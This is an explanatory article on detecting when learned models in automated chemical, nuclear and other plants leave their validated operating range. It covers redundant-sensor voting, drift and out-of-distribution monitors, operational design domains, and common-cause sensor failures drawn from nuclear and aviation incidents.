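# Detecting when a learned model in an automated plant leaves its validated range: redundant sensors, drift monitors and risk assessment

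## Why a learned model in a plant has to be watched

Chemical works, refineries, power stations and water plants run largely under automatic control. Some of their software now consists of learned models, which engineers fit to data instead of writing out as rules or equations. A learned model can estimate a quantity that no instrument measures directly, detect early signs of a fault, or adjust a valve. Engineers can rely on it only within its validated range, the set of plant conditions in which they have tested it and shown it to be accurate enough for its use. A plant can leave that range without anyone intending it to, and the model will keep producing numbers at the same rate and in the same format. The plant therefore needs a monitor, a separate check on whether a sensor or learned model can be trusted at that moment.

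### The layers of plant automation

The basic unit of plant automation is a loop. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures and flows, and transmitters send the readings to a controller. The controller compares each reading with the set point, which is the value the operators want, and calculates a correction. An actuator, usually a valve or a pump, carries out the correction, and the sensors measure the result. The standard controller is the PID controller, which adds three corrections proportional to the present error, the error accumulated so far (the integral) and the rate at which the error is changing (the derivative). It has three adjustable numbers, and an engineer can work out on paper how it will respond.

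A protection system separate from this loop is used only to shut the plant down automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers call this shutdown a trip. The protection system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, so that a fault in the controller does not disable it. Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, and a higher level typically means more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on design and operation (National Academies, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, 2025).

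Operators in the control room supervise the plant. Maintenance engineers and planners use its data but do not control it. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, places the important boundary around the "control loop", meaning every function that directly influences the state of the plant in real time, including those the operators perform.

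A learned model can serve in this scheme as a virtual sensor, which calculates an unmeasured quantity from measured ones; a fault detector, which flags unusual patterns in the readings; or a controller, which moves the actuators. Bye does not think protection systems are ready for any of these uses. Designers of protection systems rely on diversity (different kinds of equipment for the same task), analogue backup and formal methods (mathematical proof that software meets its specification), and the nuclear industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital electronics in them.

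### What plants were using in 2026

There are few counts of how many plants use learned models for each purpose, and much of the public information comes from vendors promoting their products. Still, learned models seem in general to be more common in uses further removed from direct control of the plant.

Advisory tools have spread fastest. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had the chance to adopt AI in 2026 and that most did. These products are mostly language models for paperwork. One, NIVA, uses regulatory guides and industry standards to answer plain-language questions, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Such tools provide information to people and are not used in plant operations, so their popularity is weak evidence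 about models that work on live instrument readings.

Maintenance is the older use. Bye traces it at Halden to the 1990s, when researchers used early learned models to validate signals and calibrate instruments, and observes that many industries, including nuclear, now use machine learning to judge the condition of equipment. Eggers and Anderson (2023), in *Twenty Years and Counting*, report that the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain had monitored its sensors this way, with regulatory approval, since 2005. The US regulator accepted the same method for setting calibration intervals only in 2021, and two years later such applications were still not in wide use in US plants. Part of the method's appeal is that technicians doing routine calibration often left a sensor in error when they meant to correct it. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023), in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria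 Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, found that every use of AI at nuclear plants was outside the safety-related systems. Bye's account suggests that this was still true in 2026.

Chemical producers can also buy fault detectors. In Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, one vendor describes models that learn the normal pattern across thousands of process variables and flag departures before conventional alarms go off. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) covers a similar product, meant to help operators resolve problems sooner. Both vendors present their software as an aid to staff.

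Virtual sensors are harder to classify, because their estimates can be displayed as advice or fed to a controller that acts on them. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release, announced that its CENTUM control system would include AI functions as standard from 19 November 2026. One is a virtual sensor that estimates a concentration or a product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and displays the weight of each input, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary written by AI agents. The other is a learned controller that runs on the same hardware as the ordinary control loops.

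Learned controllers have been used in working plants, but their record is short. One from Yokogawa ran two valves of a butadiene distillation column in Japan for 35 days in early 2022. The plant's owner officially adopted it in 2023, and Le Fil IA reports that it cut the steam needed to hold the liquid level by 40 per cent compared with manual operation. Yokogawa (2025) then reported several coordinated control agents at work in Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In June 2026, Honeywell announced a product for the petrochemical company Borouge International (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations*, 2026). Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* describes an optimiser for water plants that keeps learning while it works alongside the existing controls. This makes validation harder, because the model running a month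 later is not quite the one engineers tested. Nuclear researchers are still running demonstrations, such as one on Purdue University's reactor.

Learned models that act on the plant are in commercial use at a handful of named sites. Including one in CENTUM as standard could quickly increase that number. Yokogawa has installed 30,000 or more CENTUM systems since 1975, but that figure is a poor guide to how many plants will train a model and switch it on.

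### A reactor as an example

In an invented example plant, a chemical reactor runs near 80 °C. The reaction gives off heat, which coolant carries away. Three transmitters, A, B and C, are redundant sensors because they all measure the reactor temperature. Each has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, so about 95 per cent of the readings from a healthy transmitter fall within 0.4 °C of the true value.

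The operators care about the concentration of product, but laboratory measurements of it are too slow to control the reactor. A learned model estimates the concentration from temperature, feed flow and coolant flow, and the estimate sets the coolant valve. The valve opens when the estimate is above target, which cools the reactor and slows the reaction, and closes a little when the estimate is below target, which lets the reactor warm.

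The training data covered temperatures from 75 to 85 °C and feed rates from 40 to 60 kg/min. Coolant flow was always high when the feed rate was high, because more feed means more heat to remove. A protection system with its own transmitters trips the reactor at 95 °C.

Between 85 and 95 °C, the model controls the coolant valve under conditions outside its training data, but the temperature is too low to trigger the protection system.

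### Good between the data points, bad beyond them

Fitting a model means choosing parameters that make its errors on the training data small. Learned models are often very good at interpolation, which is predicting between data points. If those points are close together and the true relation is smooth, they limit how wrong a prediction can be. Fitting does not penalise errors beyond the data, so predictions there (extrapolation) depend on whatever shape the model happens to have.

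A straight-line model is enough to show the effect. If a reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C, a common rule of thumb, and is 1 at 80 °C, then it is 0.71 at 75 °C and 1.41 at 85 °C. A line through those two points is wrong by at most about 6 per cent between them. At 95 °C, where the reaction releases heat faster, the line gives 2.12 but the true rate is 2.83, so the estimate is 25 per cent too low.

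Extrapolation can also happen with every input inside its own training range. Put feed and coolant flow each on a scale from −1, the lowest value in training, to +1, the highest, and write them *f* and *w*. Suppose that at 80 °C the true concentration, in percentage points above or below its usual value, is

*c* = −3*f* + 2*w*

The feed term has a minus sign because more feed leaves less time to react. At a fixed temperature, more coolant means the reaction is giving off more heat and so making more product. In the training data the two flows rose and fell together, so *w* = *f*, and the formula reduces to *c* = −*f*. A model that ignores coolant flow and outputs −*f* fits those data perfectly. So does a model with any other pair of weights that add up to −1, and we could not distinguish these models with any amount of further data of the same kind.

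When the feed is high and the coolant flow is low (*f* = +1, *w* = −1), the true concentration is 5 points below usual, but the model estimates that it is 1 point below. An estimate of −1 doesn't look unusual, because the model produced it in training whenever the feed was high. The controller therefore corrects for a shortfall of 1 point instead of 5. Unreacted feed builds up in the vessel, where it can later react and release its heat all at once.

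Some types of model can only produce outputs that look normal. A random forest averages the results from the training cases most similar to the current input, so it can never output a concentration outside the range in its training data, however unusual the input. An operator who watches only the estimate would see no sign that the input was abnormal.

The software runs as designed and the hardware is sound, so none of this counts as a breakdown in the usual sense. But the National Academies point out that in conventional safety engineering, a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe, depends on the system operating in environments similar to those its designers considered. Engineers can usually describe that environment in a few lines for a PID loop on a tank, but a learned model's environment is partly implicit in a data set, including operating habits such as always raising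 two flows together.

Bye proposes basing trust in a learned controller on confinement, which means giving it a limited set of inputs and outputs, testing it for its intended use, and having a backup safety system deal with the consequences if it fails. He adds that machine-learning algorithms can, to some extent, be shown to give the same output for the same input, and so resemble ordinary deterministic software. This seems right but incomplete. Confinement limits which signals reach the model, but the problem described above comes from the combination of values those signals take. A model can also give the same wrong output every time it receives the same input.

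The backup protection system also has limits. Each trip interrupts production, and each time the plant relies on the system there is a small chance that it will not act. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can be used to estimate how much a monitor reduces the danger. It calculates how often accidents would occur, based on the probabilities that parts fail and people make errors.

### Four causes of a wrong output

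Suppose that the laboratory finds the model's estimate 2 points too high. Four quite different things could be behind it.

A learned model's input may be wrong because of sensor drift, a slow growth of error in a measuring instrument that does not affect the true quantity. If the model takes its temperature from transmitter A, and A's reading has drifted up by 2 °C, then a reactor at 80 °C shows as 82 °C. The error is ten times the standard deviation of the noise, but 82 °C is an ordinary temperature for this reactor, so A's reading alone gives no cause for suspicion.

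There may also have been a process change, a lasting change in the plant or its materials that alters how the measured quantities relate to one another. For example, a catalyst ages, or deposits on the cooling surface reduce heat transfer. Evonik mentions in a November 2026 article on AI in its chemical plants that plant operators have to deal with fluctuating raw-material quality. After a process change, every instrument is still correct and every reading may be in its usual range, but the relation the model learned is out of date.

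The plant may also be operating outside the training data, for example with a feed of 65 kg/min, or with high feed and low coolant flow. The model then receives an out-of-distribution input, one unlike its training data. This can happen even when the instruments are working correctly and the chemistry is normal.

Finally, the plant itself may have a fault. If the coolant valve sticks half shut, coolant flow falls while feed stays high, and the temperature starts to climb. The inputs soon look unlike the training data, and anyone who blames this on a limitation of the model will ignore the event that most needs a response.

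| Cause | Are the readings true? | Does the learned relation still hold? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | No | Yes | Recalibrate or replace the sensor |
| Process change | Yes | No | Retrain the model and validate it again |
| Operation outside the training data | Yes | Unknown | Return to the validated range, or use a fallback |
| Plant fault | Usually | Often not | Deal with the fault, and shut down if necessary |

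A fallback is the simpler controller, procedure or safe state that takes over when the learned model is not trusted. The remedies are not interchangeable. Retraining on readings from a drifting sensor builds the sensor's error into the model, and recalibrating a healthy transmitter does not correct for an ageing catalyst. Eggers and Anderson's longer list of possible causes for an anomaly includes human actions and cyber-attacks. Those mostly fit the same scheme, since a forged reading resembles a drifting sensor and a valve that someone left half shut is a plant fault.

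In a closed loop, a drifting sensor can also push the process itself outside the training data. Suppose transmitter A drifts until it reads 6 °C too low. The model's estimate falls, the coolant valve closes a little, and the reactor warms until the estimate is back on target. If temperature dominates the estimate, it returns to target when A again reads about 80 °C. The reactor is then at about 86 °C, outside the training data, but the model's temperature input is still in the middle of its range.

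## Stating the range in which the model has been validated

A monitor needs the model's validated range written as conditions that a computer can evaluate as true or false from the data it receives. The conditions must include units and a rule for missing data, and the safe rule is that a missing value fails the check. A plant's documents may describe the range only in words such as "normal operation at usual feed rates", which are too loose for a monitor to use.

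### Separate limits let through most of the wrong combinations

The simplest way to state the range is to give each variable a lower and an upper limit. For the example reactor, these are 75 to 85 °C for temperature, 40 to 60 kg/min for feed and 80 to 120 kg/min for coolant flow. Any control system can check such limits, any operator can read them, and each new variable adds only two numbers. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that nuclear regulators, operators and technologists who worked through a hypothetical AI monitoring tool suggested boundaries of this general kind, tight enough to keep the tool within the conditions it was trained on.

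Engineers should set the limits from tests rather than copy the largest and smallest values in the data. Otherwise, a single stray start-up record would raise the upper temperature limit from 85 to 92 °C.

Even well-chosen limits on individual variables can allow combinations that never occurred in training. Suppose that in training the coolant flow always stayed within 4 kg/min of twice the feed rate. A feed of 60 kg/min with a coolant flow of 80 kg/min is within both limits, but at that feed rate the training data contain no coolant flow below 116 kg/min. This is the high-feed, low-coolant case in which the model's estimate is 4 points too high.

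Most combinations of values within the limits fall outside the range of the training data. On a chart of coolant flow against feed rate, the limits enclose a rectangle, and the training data fill a diagonal band that covers only 19 per cent of it. If a model had five such pairs of variables, its training data would cover about 0.025 per cent of the combinations within the limits.

### Describing the variables jointly

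For the reactor, engineers can easily repair the stated range by adding a rule that coolant flow must be within 4 kg/min of twice the feed rate. By the earlier formula for the true concentration, this rule limits the model's error at 80 °C to 0.4 points. A band of 10 kg/min would allow errors of up to 1 point, which might be good enough. But engineers at a real plant would not have the formula, so before widening the band they would have to run the reactor at the flows in the wider band and compare the model's estimates with laboratory results.

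A person can spot one such relation on a chart, but with dozens of variables, engineers need a systematic way to describe the region the data occupy.

One candidate is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every training point. In two dimensions, its boundary is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. For the reactor, the hull would nearly match the diagonal band and so exclude high feed with low coolant. But it also includes gaps in the data. If the reactor made one product at 40 to 45 kg/min and another at 55 to 60, the hull would include 50 kg/min, where the reactor never ran.

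Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, measured this effect using data from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They left out the records in which two aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The hull of the remaining data still accepted 54.7 per cent of test points from the missing region.

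As variables are added, the hull starts to make the opposite error and reject good inputs. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used a trained network to turn small photographs into lists of numbers, and counted how many new photographs fell inside the hull of the training set. The share was 92 per cent with 10 of the numbers, 21 per cent with 20 and zero with 30. To keep the share constant, the amount of training data had to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Image models still do well on new photographs, so lying outside the hull is poor evidence of a wrong answer. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed that such networks extrapolate, but also found that closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than hull membership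 did.

A hull probably works better on plant readings than on image features, because mass and heat balances link many of the readings, so the data vary in fewer independent directions. Sensor noise reduces this advantage by adding a little variation in every direction. A hull is reasonable for a model with three inputs, but with thirty loosely related inputs it could raise alarms much of the time in a healthy plant.

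A second approach follows the density of the data. Christensen and colleagues place a bell-shaped function α on each training point, equal to 1 at the point and falling towards 0 with distance, and combine all *N* of them into one score:

*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *α*ₙ(*x*)), with *n* = *N*

A condition that scores 0.5 from each of two training points, and almost nothing from the rest, has a combined score of 0.75. It counts as inside the range if this score reaches a threshold set using good records held back from the fitting. With 999 such records and a tolerance of 1 per cent for wrongly excluding good conditions, the threshold is the tenth-lowest combined score among those records. The tolerance holds only while future good records resemble the ones held back.

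This method wrongly accepted 4.2 per cent of points in the missing collision-avoidance region, and 0.55 per cent once the researchers supplied examples of points to reject. A plant could use records of past upsets as such examples. The method can do worse with more variables. In an artificial test with five variables and a fixed threshold of 0.5, it accepted 86 per cent of the points it should have rejected. With thresholds set from held-back records, it rejected at least 93.6 per cent of outside points in every test, including those with five variables.

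The method also has drawbacks that do not depend on the number of variables. In its basic form, each check compares the new reading with every stored training point. Repeated records distort the region, so the data need thinning first if the plant sits at one steady state for weeks. The region also covers the conditions in the data, which does not exactly match where the model is safe to use. It can include dangerous conditions that were recorded and leave out harmless ones that were not. In the collision-avoidance data, a threshold meant to exclude 10 per cent of good records accepted only 59 per cent of the test points within the system's intended range, because the recorded flights did not cover much of that range.

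Physical constraints can reduce the number of situations that need testing by ruling out combinations that cannot occur. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) divides the situations facing an aircraft collision-avoidance system into 192,000 cells by height difference, climb rate and time to closest approach. If two aircraft approach each other vertically at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, they can close only 533 feet in 10 seconds, so a pair 1,000 feet apart vertically and 10 seconds from closest approach needs no test. Removing such cells, along with those in which the aircraft were moving apart, left 76,416. The 1.97 million records in a data set not collected for this purpose fell in only 2,001 of them.

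The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten divisions per variable, three variables give 1,000 cells and ten give 10 billion. A year of one-minute readings could fill at most 0.005 per cent of those 10 billion. Stefani and colleagues began with 55 million cells and cut them to 192,000 before using any physics, by ignoring the system's previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flew level. Their result therefore covers only that kind of encounter.

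Engineers should exclude a combination of operating conditions only if the plant cannot reach it even briefly. In the reactor, a stuck valve can produce high feed with low coolant for several minutes. The plant could not hold that state, since the reactor would warm up, so a constraint based on a steady-state heat balance would exclude it even though it is the case that matters.

For a model with few inputs, separate limits on each input plus a few written joint rules are probably the best start, because people can review them. A density check can then catch combinations the rules don't cover.

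### Conditions that the inputs do not show

A model's input values can look familiar even when the plant around it has changed. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, reviewed 94 studies of monitoring and argue that learned models fail when the systems around them no longer match what training assumed, a mismatch that unusual input values may or may not reveal. They also note that engineers often keep their monitoring rules only in chat messages or personal notes. A plant needs these rules in one controlled document that covers the condition of the surrounding system as well as input values.

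The first limits to state are those on rates of change, because a model validated in steady operation may be wrong during a fast transient. For example, a temperature sensor in a protective sleeve lags behind the process. If the lag is one minute and the reactor warms by 2 °C per minute, the sensor reads about 2 °C low even though it is not faulty.

Plant configuration matters because the same readings can mean different things in different configurations. Coolant from a warmer supply removes less heat at the same flow, and a different catalyst gives a different concentration at the same temperature. Operating mode matters too, because during start-up or cleaning the vessel may not contain the usual mixture.

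The range must also include the condition of the instruments, as the model's tested accuracy assumed good readings. If a transmitter can drift by 0.05 °C a month, then a year after calibration it may be wrong by 0.6 °C, three times the standard deviation of its noise. A written range for the reactor might look like this, with invented values:

| Item | Condition | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
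| Temperature | 75 to 85 °C | Live reading |
| Feed flow | 40 to 60 kg/min | Live reading |
| Coolant flow | 80 to 120 kg/min, and within 4 kg/min of twice the feed flow | Live readings |
| Rate of change | Temperature changing by no more than 0.5 °C per minute | Last ten minutes of readings |
| Configuration | Usual catalyst grade and coolant supply | Production record, valve positions |
| Operating mode | Normal production for at least an hour | Control system |
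| Sensor health | No fault signal, and transmitters A, B and C in agreement | Transmitters |
| Calibration age | No more than six months | Maintenance database |

Several rows depend on records people keep by hand. If a technician changes the catalyst and forgets to log it, the configuration check will still pass.

### The operational design domain

Other industries call such a list an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to automated driving, where an ODD might restrict a car to certain roads, weather and times of day. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the term for machine learning and applies it to the individual learned component, with a separate concept, the operational domain,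 for the whole system. Christensen and colleagues divide an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters constrain one another. In the reactor table, the limits on the two flows belong to the taxonomy, and the rule linking them belongs to the ontology.

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) is the latest issue of the guidance that is past the proposal stage. EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June and still listed it as proposed in a paper for a conference that September. The guidance does not bind chemical plants, but plant engineers could borrow its requirement that the test data cover the whole ODD. Stefani and colleagues point out that it does not settle how a developer should prove this coverage. It also leaves the format of the list open, so Werner and Christensen (2026) devised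 a tabular language for it in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*.

An ODD describes the conditions the designers intend, which can easily differ from the validated range that tests have supported. When Dario and colleagues compared an existing set of training images for a landing system with the ODD written for that system, only 64 per cent of the images fell within the ODD. If the reactor's designers intend it to run at up to 65 kg/min of feed but have tested the model only to 60, the monitor should use 60 as its limit until someone does the missing tests.

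### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues divide monitors by what they examine. An ODD monitor compares the operating conditions with the written list, often using information that the model never receives. Most are sets of explicit rules, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods. If operators load a more active catalyst while temperature and flows stay normal, the inputs still resemble the training data and the model processes them as usual. Its estimate is now wrong, and only the check on the catalyst grade can show it.

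An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the inputs with the training data, for instance by their distance from the nearest examples. It can catch a combination that the written list omits. Suppose that during training the operators always kept the reactor below 80 °C when the feed was above 55 kg/min, and nobody wrote this down. The reactor now runs at 84 °C with a feed of 58 kg/min and a coolant flow of 116 kg/min. Every condition in the table holds, and the model's estimate may be several points wrong while remaining an ordinary-looking number that changes smoothly. The OOD monitor raises an alarm because no training record is similar. (A monitor on the model's internal states might also react, depending on the model.)

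The last kind is the out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor, which checks the model's internal states or outputs for signs of error. Suppose the model fits the data badly in one small region, so that a 0.1 °C change at ordinary conditions makes its estimate jump by 3 points within a second. The conditions are on the list and the inputs are familiar, but the real concentration in a vessel that holds twenty minutes' worth of feed cannot change that fast. An OMS monitor that checks for impossible jumps will flag the estimate.

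Many published methods are called OOD but work on a model's internal states. Dario and colleagues class these as OMS monitors, because an alarm based on those states could mean either an unfamiliar input or a mistake on a familiar one. The distinction matters in practice because the three kinds of monitor caught largely different errors in their runway-detection experiment.

All three can miss sensor drift. When transmitter A reads 2 °C too high, as in the earlier example, its reading is still within the limits, common in the training data and likely to produce a normal-looking estimate. Of the conditions in the table, only the requirement that A, B and C agree would reveal the error.

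## Comparing redundant sensors with one another

The written range for the example reactor requires transmitters A, B and C to agree. Even healthy transmitters rarely show the same number, so engineers have to decide how large a difference to accept and what temperature to give the learned model when the readings differ by more.

### What two sensors can show

With only A and B, the monitor subtracts one reading from the other and compares the result with a disagreement limit. Each transmitter's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.2, or 0.28 °C. If the limit is 1 °C, noise alone will exceed it about once in 2,500 readings, or every day or two at one reading a minute. Designers can avoid most of these false alarms by raising an alarm only if the difference stays above the limit for a set time. For example, the Boeing 737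 has two sensors for the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to French accident investigators quoted in Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*, a warning appears when the two differ by more than 10 degrees for at least ten seconds.

Suppose that A reads 80.0 °C, B reads 81.5 °C, and the difference persists. If the true temperature is *T* and the errors of the two transmitters are *a* and *b*, then

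B − A = (*T* + *b*) − (*T* + *a*) = *b* − *a*

The true temperature cancels out of the difference between the two readings, leaving one known number and two unknown errors. A could be 1.5 °C too low, B could be 1.5 °C too high, or each could be off by half that amount. The average, 80.75 °C, is off by 0.75 °C if either transmitter is right. Acting on the higher reading isn't clearly safe either, because overcooling the reactor lets unreacted feed build up.

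When two sensors disagree, their past readings sometimes show which one is faulty. AeroInside's *Transavia France B738 at Paris on Feb 8th 2018* describes recordings from a 737 in which the left sensor moved freely while the right one changed in longer and longer steps. This pattern was visible from March 2015, almost three years before the flight in the title, and indicated that the right sensor was faulty. Ding (2004), in *Inferential Modeling and Independent Component Analysis for Redundant Sensor Validation*, developed a statistical method that splits the readings into independent components over time. When the plant was steady, the method could identify which of two sensors was drifting, but methods of this kind commonly failed during rapid changes.

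### How a third sensor settles the question

A third transmitter, C, has drifted up by 1.5 °C. When the reactor is at 80.0 °C, A reads 80.1 °C, B reads 79.9 °C and C reads 81.5 °C. A and B differ by 0.2 °C, well under the 1 °C limit, but C differs from A by 1.4 °C and from B by 1.6 °C, both over the limit. If only one transmitter is wrong, it must be C.

The software still needs a single temperature to pass on. It could average all three readings, reject outliers before averaging, or take the middle reading.

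| Method | Result when C reads 81.5 °C | Result when C fails and reads 200 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all three | 80.5 °C | 120.0 °C |
| Average after rejecting outliers | 80.0 °C | 80.0 °C |
| Middle value | 80.1 °C | 80.1 °C |

Some systems find outliers by comparing each reading with the average of all three, but a bad reading pulls the average towards itself. If C is wrong by *d*, the average is wrong by *d*/3, so C lies 2*d*/3 from the average and the two healthy transmitters lie *d*/3 from it. With a limit of 0.6 °C, the software rejects C once it has drifted by 0.9 °C. But if C suddenly jumps by more than 1.8 °C, all three readings are further from the average than the limit allows. The software should therefore drop only the furthest reading, recalculate the average and test again. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *On-line Monitoring for Improving Performance of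 Nuclear Power Plants* (2008) also covers weighted averages, which give some sensors more influence than others.

The middle value needs no limit, because it stays between the readings of A and B however wrong C becomes. A faulty C reduces accuracy only slightly. If C is stuck high, the middle value is always the higher of A and B, which on average is 0.11 °C above the true temperature. More seriously, the result looks normal while C is broken. Unless the software also compares the readings and reports C, nobody repairs it, and if A then fails high as well, the middle value will be wrong.

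With a fourth transmitter, D, the software can reject one reading and still have three to compare. It can also average the two middle values. But four readings can split evenly. If A and B read 80 °C while C and D read 81.5 °C, there is no majority, and the software cannot tell which pair is right, just as it could not choose between two disagreeing sensors.

### The meaning of "2 out of 3"

A protection system only has to determine whether the reactor has passed 95 °C, so it doesn't need the best estimate of the temperature. Each sensor gives a yes or a no, and the system counts the votes. In an "*M* out of *N*" arrangement, the system trips the plant when at least *M* of its *N* sensors vote yes. Engineers often shorten "2 out of 3" to 2oo3.

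Raising *M* makes spurious trips (unnecessary shutdowns) less likely, because *M* sensors have to be wrong at once to cause one. It also makes missed trips more likely, because the system misses a real emergency if *N* − *M* + 1 sensors fail to respond, and that number falls as *M* rises.

| Arrangement | Failures that block a needed trip | False high readings that cause a spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
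| 1 out of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 out of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 out of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 out of 4 | 3 | 2 |

Two sensors can be configured to tolerate a single failure of one type or the other, but not both. Three sensors can tolerate both, which explains much of the appeal of 2-out-of-3 voting. When one of the three is out for repair, the plant has to run on 1-out-of-2 or 2-out-of-2 voting until the sensor is back, whereas a 2-out-of-4 system that loses a sensor becomes 2 out of 3. These counts assume that sensors fail independently, so the actual benefit depends on how likely they are to fail together.

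### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the three transmitters again read 80.1, 79.9 and 81.5 °C, but the reactor is actually at 81.5 °C. C is accurate, but A and B both read about 1.5 °C too low because a technician calibrated them against the same faulty reference thermometer.

The differences between the readings are the same as when C had drifted, so every method gives the same result. The outlier test rejects C, and the model receives a temperature of 80.0 °C. If reaction rates double with every 10 °C rise, the reaction is running 11 per cent faster than it would at that temperature. The check that the temperature is below 85 °C will keep passing until the reactor reaches about 86.5 °C. If a technician then adjusts C to match the other two, the plant loses its last correct reading and the disagreement alarm clears.

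Agreement among a majority of sensors is good evidence only if their errors have separate causes. Redundant sensors are often the same model, installed on the same vessel and maintained by the same people, so their errors can share a cause. Regulators and investigators have documented the consequences.

### Oil leaks in pressure transmitters

The instrument maker Rosemount sold nuclear plants pressure transmitters with a sealed, oil-filled sensing module. After several failed at the Millstone 3 plant in 1987, the company found that the oil was slowly leaking out because of a faulty glass-to-metal seal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned all US reactor operators about the problem in 1990. Its *Bulletin 90-01* (1990) put the number of confirmed failures at about 91, and *Bulletin No. 90-01, Supplement 1* (1992) added about 50 more.

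Some leaking transmitters drifted, which a comparison with their neighbours could reveal. Others responded slowly to pressure changes or could not follow them at all. While the pressure is steady, a slow transmitter can show the same value as a healthy one. Several transmitters could therefore agree with one another and still be late to register the change that should trip the reactor. The NRC contrasted these leaks with electronic faults, which plant staff routinely notice on the readout or in periodic tests.

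The NRC later found that high operating pressure was the strongest predictor of a leak, followed by time in service, then manufacturing batch. Redundant transmitters on the same system share the same operating pressure, and if the plant bought and installed them together, they probably also share a batch and time in service. The diagnostic methods the NRC accepted were based on each transmitter's own behaviour, including its response to transients and changes in its noise.

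### Gas in the water-level gauges of boiling-water reactors

In a boiling-water reactor, operators must keep the fuel covered with water. The level gauges compare the pressure in the vessel with the pressure under a reference leg, a separate column of water that condensing steam keeps full. While the reactor runs, gas can dissolve in this column. When the pressure drops, the gas comes out of solution and pushes out some of the water. The gauge then reads higher than the actual water level.

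The amount of gas in each leg depends on its leaks and pipe layout. In *Resolution of the Issues Related to Reactor Vessel Water Level Instrumentation* (1992), the NRC therefore considered it unlikely that all the gauges at a plant would be wrong by the same amount, and it expected operators to notice a mismatch between them.

This prediction could be compared with a real case five months later. On 21 January 1993, the WNP-2 reactor in Washington state was cooling down after 140 days at power when one gauge rose to 81 cm above the true level. The gauge took about two hours to recover, according to the NRC's *Bulletin 93-03* (1993). The plant owner's account, *Licensee Event Report No. 93-009-01* (Swank and Parrish, 1993), describes a second gauge that jumped by about 18 cm for a minute at a time and a third that showed no such jumps. The errors were therefore unequal, as predicted, and a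 person looking at all three gauges could have seen that something was wrong.

The automatic system could not use that clue. If a cooling pipe leaked during shutdown, two sets of valves were supposed to close when the water fell too low, but each set closed only if both of its gauges read low (2-out-of-2 logic). One gauge read too high, which would have kept its set open until the water was 81 cm below the intended trip point. The other set depended on a gauge whose readings nobody had recorded, so Swank and Parrish could not say how it would have behaved. The NRC warned that large errors in several gauges would prevent automatic isolation altogether. In the worst such draining event, the fuel could reach 1,100 °C in as little as 16 minutes if no water was added.

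While the reactor stayed at pressure, the gas remained in solution and did not disturb the readings, so nobody could have discovered it during those 140 days by comparing the gauges. When the plant shut down again in May after only 70 days at power, Swank and Parrish found errors of no more than about 17 cm on the gauge that had been worst in January, which is consistent with gas building up slowly.

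### Frozen sensors on an Airbus A320

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 on a check flight crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors. Sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight and did not move again, according to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by the BEA, the French investigation bureau.

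Albright, writing on an aviation website, reproduces the findings of the bureau's final report. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water entered two of them and froze at cruising altitude, leaving one stuck at 4.2 degrees and the other at 3.8 degrees. The monitoring system gave no warning because the two had stuck at about the same time and at almost the same angle, so their readings agreed even though neither was measuring anything.

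The crew later slowed the aircraft to test its automatic protection against stalling, which relies on the angle of attack. They waited for the protection to act, but it never did because two sensors were stuck at the cruise angle. Sensor 3 was working when the stall warning sounded. Besides the frozen sensors, another cause of the accident was that the crew improvised the test at about 3,000 feet, when Airbus's manual specified 14,000. The aircraft's computers also calculated its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight and fuel burned. They had displayed a message earlier when the two results differed, but the crew did not notice it.

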